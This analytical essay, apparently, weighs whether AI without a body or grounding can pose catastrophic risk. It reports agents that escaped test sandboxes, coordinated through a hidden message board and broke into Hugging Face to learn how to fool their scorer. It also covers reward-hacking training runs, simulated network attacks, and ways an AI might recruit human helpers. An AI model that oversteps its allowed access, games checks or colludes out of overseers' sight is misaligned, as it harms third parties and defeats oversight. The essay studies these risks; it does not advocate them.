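He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious and changes nothing else about it. The result would be a conscious system with the intelligence of a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot, and it is hard to see how that would lead to doomsday. He also quotes a converse thought experiment of Russell's, in which someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program would also be conscious gives them no reason to change that prediction.

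VanRullen accepts much of what the sceptics say about grounding. He thinks current models lack it. In his view, even models trained on images have language at their centre, and developers try to build grounding around it, whereas animals start with grounding and a few species add language. He assumes that conscious experience requires grounding, and concludes that current models are not conscious. He also rates their intelligence as fairly low. He doesn't infer that later systems will be safe, because he treats grounding as a condition of consciousness and regards its importance for thought and intelligence as a separate debate.

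His paper covers only the danger from systems that pursue harmful ends of their own and leaves out deliberate misuse, which depends mostly on the user. Consciousness seems to matter even less to misuse, since someone who wants a model's help with a crime needs only correct answers.

### A dilemma for the sceptic

Suppose a city is choosing between two systems to run its power grid, one that understands electricity and one that does not. The city tests each for a month in an accurate simulation with storms, equipment failures and surges in demand. If the system without understanding lets the lights go out, the blackout is a good reason to reject it. If both systems keep the lights on, then both can control the grid well enough to turn them off, and the second system's lack of understanding would do little to make it less dangerous.

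The same dilemma applies to the argument that a system without grounding lacks dangerous abilities. If missing grounding makes a system worse at the tasks a catastrophe would require, tests of those tasks can show the deficit, and the results are then the evidence of safety. If it doesn't make the system worse at those tasks, it gives no protection. A theory of grounding may still help researchers decide what to test, as it did when Yang and colleagues wrote questions about rotating shapes and frying fish. But once researchers have the results, missing grounding is not a further reason to feel safe.

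Searle's Chinese Room is designed to answer perfectly without understanding, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus fails when asked for help with a bear attack. Only an argument like the octopus one, which predicts failures, could reassure anyone about what AI will be able to do, and it stops being reassuring if the systems start to succeed.

The dilemma concerns only a system's ability. A system that could cause a catastrophe might have no inclination to do so, and no test of its skill would settle whether it has one.

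### What the tests could miss

The sceptic's best answer is that existing tests may miss the deficit. VanRullen thinks that models still generalize poorly beyond their training, and that they appear to improve because developers train them on more and more tasks and environments, until most tests resemble something they were trained on. A model could therefore score well on these tests and still fail at unfamiliar work.

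Testing can miss such a weakness. Vafa and colleagues' model of Manhattan taxi routes did well on ordinary trips but easily got lost when forced to take detours.

Short tasks can also hide a weakness. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability s, its errors are independent, and it can never recover from one. It then completes a task of n steps with probability sⁿ. The table gives the results for three invented systems.

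| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

All three look competent on a test of 20 steps, but on a project of 1,000 steps the first is useless and the third usually succeeds. If a lack of grounding even slightly raised the error rate per step, short tests might barely show it, while a plot to seize power would almost certainly fail. Written tests also reveal little about physical work, because a correct description of a laboratory procedure doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

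This is a good reason to expect dangerous ability to arrive later than exam results suggest, but a weaker reason to expect it never to arrive. In the table, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets a system handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Systems that check their work and correct mistakes would do better than the formula predicts. As for novelty, VanRullen says that training a model on every conceivable task might have seemed out of reach until recently, but no longer quite does. A system that has practised nearly everything would meet few unfamiliar situations. Some harmful tasks are already familiar, and practice can be enough for these without deep understanding, just as a burglar who has practised on a thousand locks of the same make can open the next one without knowing the theory.

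Tests can also underestimate a system. Wang and colleagues, for example, brought out more sensory structure in text-only models just by telling them to imagine a scene, so a poor result may be due to a poor prompt. Because tests can err in either direction, a sceptic who relies on doubts about testing should name the tasks at which ungrounded systems will keep failing. Otherwise, whenever a system passes a test, the sceptic can switch to a task that nobody has tested yet.

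### If a body turns out to be necessary

Some sceptics think that practice on a screen will never be enough. The essayist Venkatesh Rao goes further in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* and argues that special fears of AI make no more sense than a fear of ghosts. Writing when GPT-3 was the standard example, he accepts ordinary fears about the technology, such as efficient killer drones, misread X-rays and trading programs that lose billions, but thinks ordinary engineering can deal with them. He objects to the idea of an AI whose intelligence or intentions are like a person's but vastly greater. He thinks words like "intelligence" and "intentions", used in this sense, apply only to something that has experiences, which means, in a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that there is something it is like to be that thing.

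Rao adds that a system can have such experiences only if it has a world to experience. An infant senses an actual world, so it can gradually sort what it perceives into itself and everything else. He says the data scraped from the internet "isn't about anything" in this way, and that a model trained on it could have at best something like a dream, with no space, distance or relative arrangement. He likens talk of a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

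Part of this has turned out to be wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of thousands of places from the activations of models trained on text, so information about distance and arrangement does survive in the data. Rao's step from experience to ability is also weak. He mocks the idea that looking further ahead makes a machine more intelligent by pointing out that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead. But a timetable can't find another route when a bridge closes. A system that could do that, for buses and for most other things, would have the skill Bostrom defined, whether or not it had subjective experience. Rao does offer one testable reason to expect poor performance, which is that a jumble of data won't yield an efficient model of the world.

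Near the end of the essay, Rao describes how someone might build an AI worth fearing. It would have a location and a body it cared about, and its developers would train it on vast amounts of sensory data with the structure of real experience. Aligning its goals with people's might then be a real problem. He thinks getting that far is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

In a comment that another reader copied below Rao's essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks which part of this Rao finds so unlikely. Rao might think that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it won't want to crush humanity, or that it won't be able to. Byrnes disagrees with all three. He writes that "never" is a very long time and that nobody has solved the problem of aligning an AI's goals. He also expects people to eventually run essentially the same algorithms as the brain of the mathematician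 John von Neumann, a hundred times faster, in systems that can copy themselves instantly. If powerful AI needs a robot body, he expects somebody to give it one, which would leave the core of the case for concern unchanged.

This reply works against Rao, who compares the prospect with ghosts but gives no argument that embodied AI is impossible. It works less well against someone who expects a long delay. Everything Byrnes says about "never" is consistent with a wait until 2090, and running von Neumann's algorithms requires first finding out what they are.

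VanRullen makes a similar point about consciousness. Several abilities that researchers associate with it, such as forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking and reasoning deliberately, would be useful to an advanced AI. If those abilities require consciousness, he expects that scaling up current models will eventually stop bringing improvements. He expects that competition will then lead companies to build conscious AI, willingly or inadvertently, if it can be built at all. Developers have the same incentive to ground an AI in experience of the physical world, and that incentive grows the more the AI's usefulness depends on such experience.

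### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A short formula can show how much reassurance the need for grounding provides. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if powerful AI doesn't need grounding, q the chance that it does need it, and r the chance that, in that case, somebody builds grounded systems during the period in question. A catastrophe can then come about in two ways. Either grounding is unnecessary, or it is necessary and somebody supplies it:

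risk = (1 − q)p + qrp = p(1 − q(1 − r))

A sceptic who is 80% sure that grounding is necessary has q = 0.8. If r, the chance that someone builds grounded systems, is 70%, the risk is p × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.76p, so the sceptic's argument removes about a quarter of the risk. If r is only 20%, the risk is p × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or 0.36p, and the argument removes nearly two thirds. Even if r is zero, a fifth of the risk remains, because the sceptic allows a 20% chance of being wrong about grounding.

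These values are illustrative, not measured. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. If p were 10%, the two cases would give 7.6% and 3.6%. Few people would ignore a 3.6% chance of human extinction, although it is much better than 10%.

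The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Grounding is either necessary or not. In reality, it might be necessary for some dangerous tasks and irrelevant to others.
- If it is necessary, systems without it pose no catastrophic risk at all, even in the hands of people who want to cause harm.
- Grounded systems would be exactly as dangerous as ungrounded ones would have been. If they were only half as dangerous, the first case would give a factor of 0.48 instead of 0.76.
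- Delay makes no difference to p. But people might use the extra time to make AI safer, or they might waste it.

The value of r also depends heavily on the period. The same person could reasonably choose 0.2 for the next ten years and 0.7 for the next fifty. That person would find the need for grounding fairly reassuring about the near future, but much less so about the longer term. A sceptic also can't choose q and r independently. If AI will never be very useful without a body, investors have a strong reason to pay for one. To keep r low, the sceptic needs a separate argument that the engineering is extremely hard, or that people will decide not to do it.

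### Does the risk argument use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the standard argument, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument needs both premises to be about the same kind of intelligence.

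Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that only a machine that thinks like the general could escape human control. A vastly improved Go program, for example, would become a threat only if it could think about things outside the game and realize, say, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But a program capable of these thoughts should also be able to think that killing people is bad, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have only thoughts of the first kind. Because people can think about their goals and sometimes change them, the two would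 expect a superintelligence to be able to do so too.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the Go program could consider whether killing people is bad, but denies that it would have to conclude so. A highly intelligent system can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and will reject the idea because it is false. If "better" means "more games won" to the program, it will likewise reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

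He makes the same point about changing goals. Imagine an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, considering whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. But switching would sometimes produce more, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the first AI switched, and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

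The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't give up paperclips for a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind. He says he would be wrong if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system could learn them, and any such system that learned them would have to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and the machine is certain to change its behaviour only if all three are true. Even then, people might not be safe, because the moral truth could favour replacing them.

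Häggström has the better argument on logic. A Go program that starts thinking about its power supply has found another means to the same end, which takes more means-ends reasoning but not a different kind of intelligence. However, his examples all involve a machine with one fixed goal, and it is far from obvious that a language model trained on the writing of millions of people has one. Müller and Cannon's doubts about fixed goals may therefore be a stronger objection, when applied to real systems, than their charge that the argument is ambiguous.

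Müller and Cannon are reassured by the idea that a machine with a broad enough understanding would reflect on its goals, so their paper doesn't support the view that AI is safe because it understands too little. They still worry about a narrower kind of machine, and write in their conclusion that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this is perhaps a catastrophic risk.

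### Sceptical forecasts, from 2023 to LeCun's today

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2023) argued that language models had no plausible way of ending humanity. He compared them to a fake hand in a sleeve. People who see the hand assume an arm is attached, and people who have a good conversation with a program assume it has the rest of a human mind. He was right to warn against judging ability by conversation alone.

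Smith's forecast has proved less accurate, because several of the limits he listed were choices that developers could reverse. He wrote that language models ran only when a person typed something, that they couldn't use a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do", and that there was no sensible way for one to direct a robot. Developers have since built agents that work through browsers and command lines, and Andon Labs has put language models in charge of a robot, though they controlled it badly. Smith's reassurance applied to chatbots, and he allowed that an autonomous AI with many functions might be able to end humanity without being as general as a person.

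LeCun has been just as dismissive for at least as long. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported LeCun's view that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he now adds that talk of extinction is making some high-school students depressed. If so, that is a reason to give warnings carefully, but it doesn't bear on whether they are true.

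In an interview with Emily Forlini (2026) on 1 October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and had no concerns about recent incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and the fault lay with the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that were supposed to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable. This may be fair criticism of the companies, and it is some reassurance about the agents' motives, but not about their ability, because a leak in a sandbox matters only if something inside can find it and get out.

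At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that systems which rely on learned information don't sufficiently understand the real world. Apart from mathematics and software development, he said, they only replay knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, because in both fields a model can practise on tasks that are checked automatically, and banks, hospitals and power stations all run on software.

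The other reasons he gave in Seoul don't depend on grounding, since each could be true or false of systems that had learned everything through robot bodies. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman system will suddenly appear. He thinks that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

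LeCun's q is close to 1, since he is convinced that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. But he founded a company to build the alternative, and in 2025 he expected a new architecture within three to five years, so his r is unlikely to be low. With q = 1 and r = 0.9, the factor is 0.9, which means missing grounding removes only a tenth of the risk. So his confidence must come almost entirely from believing that the systems he hopes to build will be safe.

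## What a system without a body can do through computers and people

A manager can close a factory just by sending emails. Machines and people often act on text, which counts against the claim that a system that only produces text cannot affect the world. Computers carry out almost any correctly written command from an account with the right permissions, while people want a reason or payment and can refuse.

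### How an agent turns text into action

Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program, often called a harness, that carries out the instructions the model writes. For example, a furniture shop might ask an agent to reorder anything running low.

1. The harness gives the model the request and a list of the commands it may use.
2. The model writes a command that asks the stock database for every item with fewer than ten left.
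3. The harness recognises this text as a command and runs it.
4. The database returns the line "oak chair, 4", and the harness adds it to the end of the model's input.
5. The model predicts text again, now with the result in its input, and writes a command that emails the supplier an order for 40 chairs.

The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the harness stops it. If the email bounces, the error message goes into the input too, and the model can look for another address. A few days later a lorry delivers 40 chairs, although the model only predicted text.

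How much an agent can affect therefore depends on what its harness connects it to. For some training and testing, developers run its commands in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud.

Whether this loop counts as experience depends partly on what the agent is working with. In software, a model can act on things directly by writing text. A file is a string of symbols, and so is the command that deletes it, so a model that writes the command acts on the file itself, then gets a result showing whether the command worked. Critics' objection to text-trained systems, that the word "kettle" is not a kettle and can't be used to boil water, therefore mostly doesn't apply to software. Harnad asks for a robot that learns by doing the right thing with the right kind of thing and being corrected, but his reason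 for asking applies to files as well as to physical objects such as mushrooms.

What an agent learns by acting differs from human experience in two important ways. First, its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so what it finds out lasts only as long as the text stays in its input, unless someone saves it or uses it for further training. Second, many symbols in software stand for things outside it. An agent can change a warehouse database's count of chairs from 4 to 400 without adding a chair, and it may get no correction until a customer complains. Searle would add that the agent is still only handling symbols, and he may be right, but its commands work regardless.

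### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into computers is a good test of what a system can do without a body, because the whole job happens in software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones for models to attack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it.

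The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The model also solved 73% of expert-level exercises that each test a single skill. Before April 2025, no model had completed any exercise at expert level.

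Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that a newer version of the model later finished the attack in six of ten attempts. Tokenfeed is a small news site, so this figure is less secure than the institute's own. By the earlier formula sⁿ, where s is the chance of getting each step right, the two results imply

s³² = 0.3, so s ≈ 96.3%

s³² = 0.6, so s ≈ 98.4%

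On this simple model, a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the success rate of the whole attack. But with only ten attempts, chance could also explain the difference. Tokenfeed also reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones.

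The simulations were easier than many real targets. They had no defenders and no software to detect intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute also gave the model network access and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. Three months later, agents built by OpenAI attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

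### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent had to use did not allow a break-in. OpenAI says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

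On 8 July, agents that were stuck found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

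From 11 July, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of this activity.

METR judged that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check *how* they had got each flag. They wanted to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. Earlier accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing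 sandbox error*, Huo (2026) told American radio listeners in August that Hugging Face caught the intruders before they could get the "cheat sheet".

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack did not raise their scores. A sceptic could fairly call this a failure typical of a system that relies on what it has read. The agents did run some experiments, and a few ended their own runs to gather information for the others, but they kept their mistaken belief. Although the belief was false, it was the main reason for a real break-in.

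METR's figures for the number of agents and messages are more reliable than its judgement of the agents' aim. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says in a summary with the same title that the attacking agents gave various reasons for joining, of which learning about the scorer was the most common, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

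### Does LeCun's reading support his conclusion?

In his interview with Forlini, LeCun blamed the sandboxes and said that the agents had done what people asked.

The evidence about the sandboxes largely supports him. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed a message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize that agents were communicating. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during tests. OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out of their sandboxes, but Huo reports that in the Anthropic and Meta cases, the contractor that built the sandboxes had left an opening to the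 internet by mistake, and the models attacked those companies instead of practice targets.

It is less clear that the agents did what people had asked. OpenAI had asked them to break into a practice program, and it describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of the "dangerous actions that no human directed". The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a view close to LeCun's in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, arguing that getting around restrictions and into servers is what these systems are for, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Alan Woodward, an outside expert quoted by Scientific American, also denied that the agent was "running amok". They are right that the agents were still working on a test that OpenAI had set.

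In their written reasoning, the agents also distinguished between the two. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and outside the likely scope of its task, then treated the goal as a reason to continue. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, which argues that the agents were obeying rather than rebelling, reports that a minority refused to take part. If some agents refused while others on similar tasks went ahead, the instructions alone did not determine what they did. Training probably had some influence. OpenAI found that one training run that contributed to the internal model had rewarded attempts at complex cheating, and that these attempts became more common during the run.

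Some of the argument about the incident is about blame. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* contrasts Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who called the incident a wake-up call, with Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Dignum objects to calling an agent reckless when a company designed it, deployed it and failed to contain it. She has a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether the agents had any aims of their own. A company can be entirely to blame for a system that does things nobody asked for, just as an owner can be for a dog.

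If LeCun is right on both counts, agents that were only following instructions broke into a company, so an ordinary instruction and a faulty sandbox are enough to cause a break-in. People will keep giving instructions, and three leading developers disclosed leaks within a few weeks of each other. Most industrial accidents are preventable and still happen, so such incidents could continue even if they are, as LeCun says, totally preventable. Someone who wants an attack won't build a sandbox. According to Huo, researchers worry more about criminals and governments using these abilities than about agents that go rogue. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

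LeCun's reading therefore gives little support to his lack of concern about extinction. By contrast, one of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A break-in that exposed a limited amount of data cannot establish that forecast. It is much better evidence against the idea that a system without a body can't do anything.

### How well language models persuade people

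A system that only produces text can also act through people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. To measure the effect, the researchers compared each group's change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

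| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the model that had beaten them and could see the reply it would have generated at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no debater's estimated effect exceeded the models' average.

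The models were more persuasive because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. A sceptic can reasonably say that none of this requires a deep understanding of people, but outside an experiment nothing holds a model to human speed.

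In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the model by about 21p. Participants also rated the model as more empathetic than the canvassers.

Much of this advantage had faded when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The models' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people outside a study will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments. Human persuaders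 might do better face to face.

### People as hands

A common objection to worrying about language models is that a dangerous AI would have to affect the physical world. Häggström (2023), in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, answers that people are an excellent alternative to robots, and that an AI would need the ability to manipulate them socially. One of his examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

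A system without a body could get physical work done with less manipulation than Häggström suggests. People deliver parcels, rent out storage and assemble equipment every day for customers they never meet, on written instructions and for ordinary pay. A courier doesn't need to be persuaded and seldom asks who placed the order. A system with money could therefore buy physical work much as a business does. Other people might help knowingly, because they share the system's goal or set it themselves.

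*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI might contribute to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, includes "AI Has No Body" among the objections it discusses. For an AI acting on its own, it lists the conditions for such a risk as capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A body isn't on the list, and access to other people's machines and labour could let an AI do much of what it would otherwise need a body to do.

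They also warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest. This applies to both kinds of result here, since taking over a simulated network and persuading someone to donate 21p are each evidence for a single step. An account of extinction would also have to explain why nobody managed to intervene and why people scattered across the world failed to survive or adapt.

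### Money, identity, detection and refusal

Hiring people costs money, and so does running the system that hires them. In 2023, Häggström quoted a report that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to gather resources and copy itself. Models have improved greatly since, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't have to pay for computing power, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. An independent system that wanted hundreds of agents working for days would need a large income or a lot of stolen computing power. It would also need to keep running, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended.

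Earning and spending money usually requires an identity. Banks ask for documents, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many of the platforms where AI could reach people require users to log in and prove who they are. They expect these checks to become stricter, but one willing or deceived person can pass most of them for an AI, as the helper does in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment about an AI that earns money online. The system would then depend on that person, who might lose patience, get caught or tell others.

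Noticing the agents' behaviour was not enough to stop it, because the people who later had to respond did not know what their colleagues had seen. The first agent left a message for others on 12 May, during training. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the break-in to its own agents the next day.

People can also refuse to do what a system asks. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. The model was much more persuasive, but just over half of those who talked to it still didn't change sides, and they were only asked for an opinion. Very few people would commit a serious crime because a stranger made a good argument for it.

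A system could contact a great many people, though, and would need only a few to agree. What limits this approach is that each request is also a chance for someone to report it. Suppose that a system makes an openly criminal request to one person at a time. Each person agrees with probability a, reports it with probability d, and otherwise ignores it. If the responses are independent, the chance of recruiting k helpers before anyone reports the plan is

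(a / (a + d))ᵏ

If people are as likely to agree to help as to report the plan, the chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it is 50%, but the chance of finding ten is 0.1%. If they are nine times as likely to report it, the chance of finding one is 10%. These probabilities are invented, and the formula assumes that a single report ends the plan, which is doubtful given OpenAI's missed warnings. But it explains why a large conspiracy is much harder to recruit for than a small one, no matter how many people the system can contact.

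The formula also assumes that people know what they are being asked to do. Someone hired to collect a sealed box has nothing to report, so d is close to zero and a system could hire many such people. Refusal therefore protects less against a plan made up of ordinary errands than against tasks that look wrong to the person doing them. Such a plan would still need people with the right skills, and some of the work, such as growing a virus in a laboratory or keeping a power station running, is not an ordinary errand.

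## Where physical skill and labour still stand in the way

A beginner can follow every line of a laboratory protocol and still kill the cells. The sceptic's case is much stronger for harms that require trained physical skill and suitable facilities than for hacking, because written commands alone can't carry out the physical work. Biological weapons are the usual example. If the necessary skill is hard enough to pass on, a model that has learned all of published biology may add little to what an attacker could already do.

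### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

Tacit knowledge is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives the definition used by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology. They define it as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly, and perhaps nobody can, so documents and computer files are a poor way to store it or pass it on.

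MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would give its staff too little to do. The work eventually took thousands of people, many of whom dealt with engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat some of the inventing.

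But the first nuclear weapon designers had nobody to learn from, and they tested a bomb a little over two years after their laboratory opened. A large, well-funded organisation can evidently build tacit knowledge from nothing, so the need for it protects better against individuals and small groups than against states.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, made a similar argument about biological weapons. Drawing on past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, she found that gathering the right information and expertise did not guarantee success, which also depended on intangible factors. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs describes the main obstacles as maintaining tacit knowledge and combining the work of scientists, engineers and managers. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of someone in a garage whose cultures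 keep failing, and who may not learn for weeks that the ventilation is bringing in dust from a building site next door, which an experienced worker may notice.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, doubts that AI changes this. She thinks new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). The Georgetown article adds that since the 1980s people have expected each advance in biotechnology to put weapons within reach of the untrained. That record is a good reason for caution about the next such warning, but it is less informative about language models, because earlier tools, such as machines that make DNA, could not answer questions or suggest from a photograph why an experiment failed.

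### Skill that people can write down or buy

"Tacit knowledge" covers several kinds of knowledge, some much harder to acquire than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, separates expert judgement that could be written down but mostly hasn't been, physical skill, and know-how that a team holds jointly. By the paper's estimate, a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, and learns to recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

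Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which about 7,500 students a year learn well enough to enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. They show convincingly that the skills can be learned, although those students have teachers and working laboratories. It is much harder to judge whether basic skills would be enough for a weapon, because a public demonstration would itself be dangerous.

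Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, which shows that a determined individual can sometimes do such work. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and chemicals are more predictable than living cultures.

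Another way round missing skill is to pay for it. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company, runs a laboratory in Boston where robots carry out experiments that customers design. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to this laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments for the robots to carry out. Over six months and more than 36,000 experiments, the cost fell to $422 per gram, below the previous record of $698.

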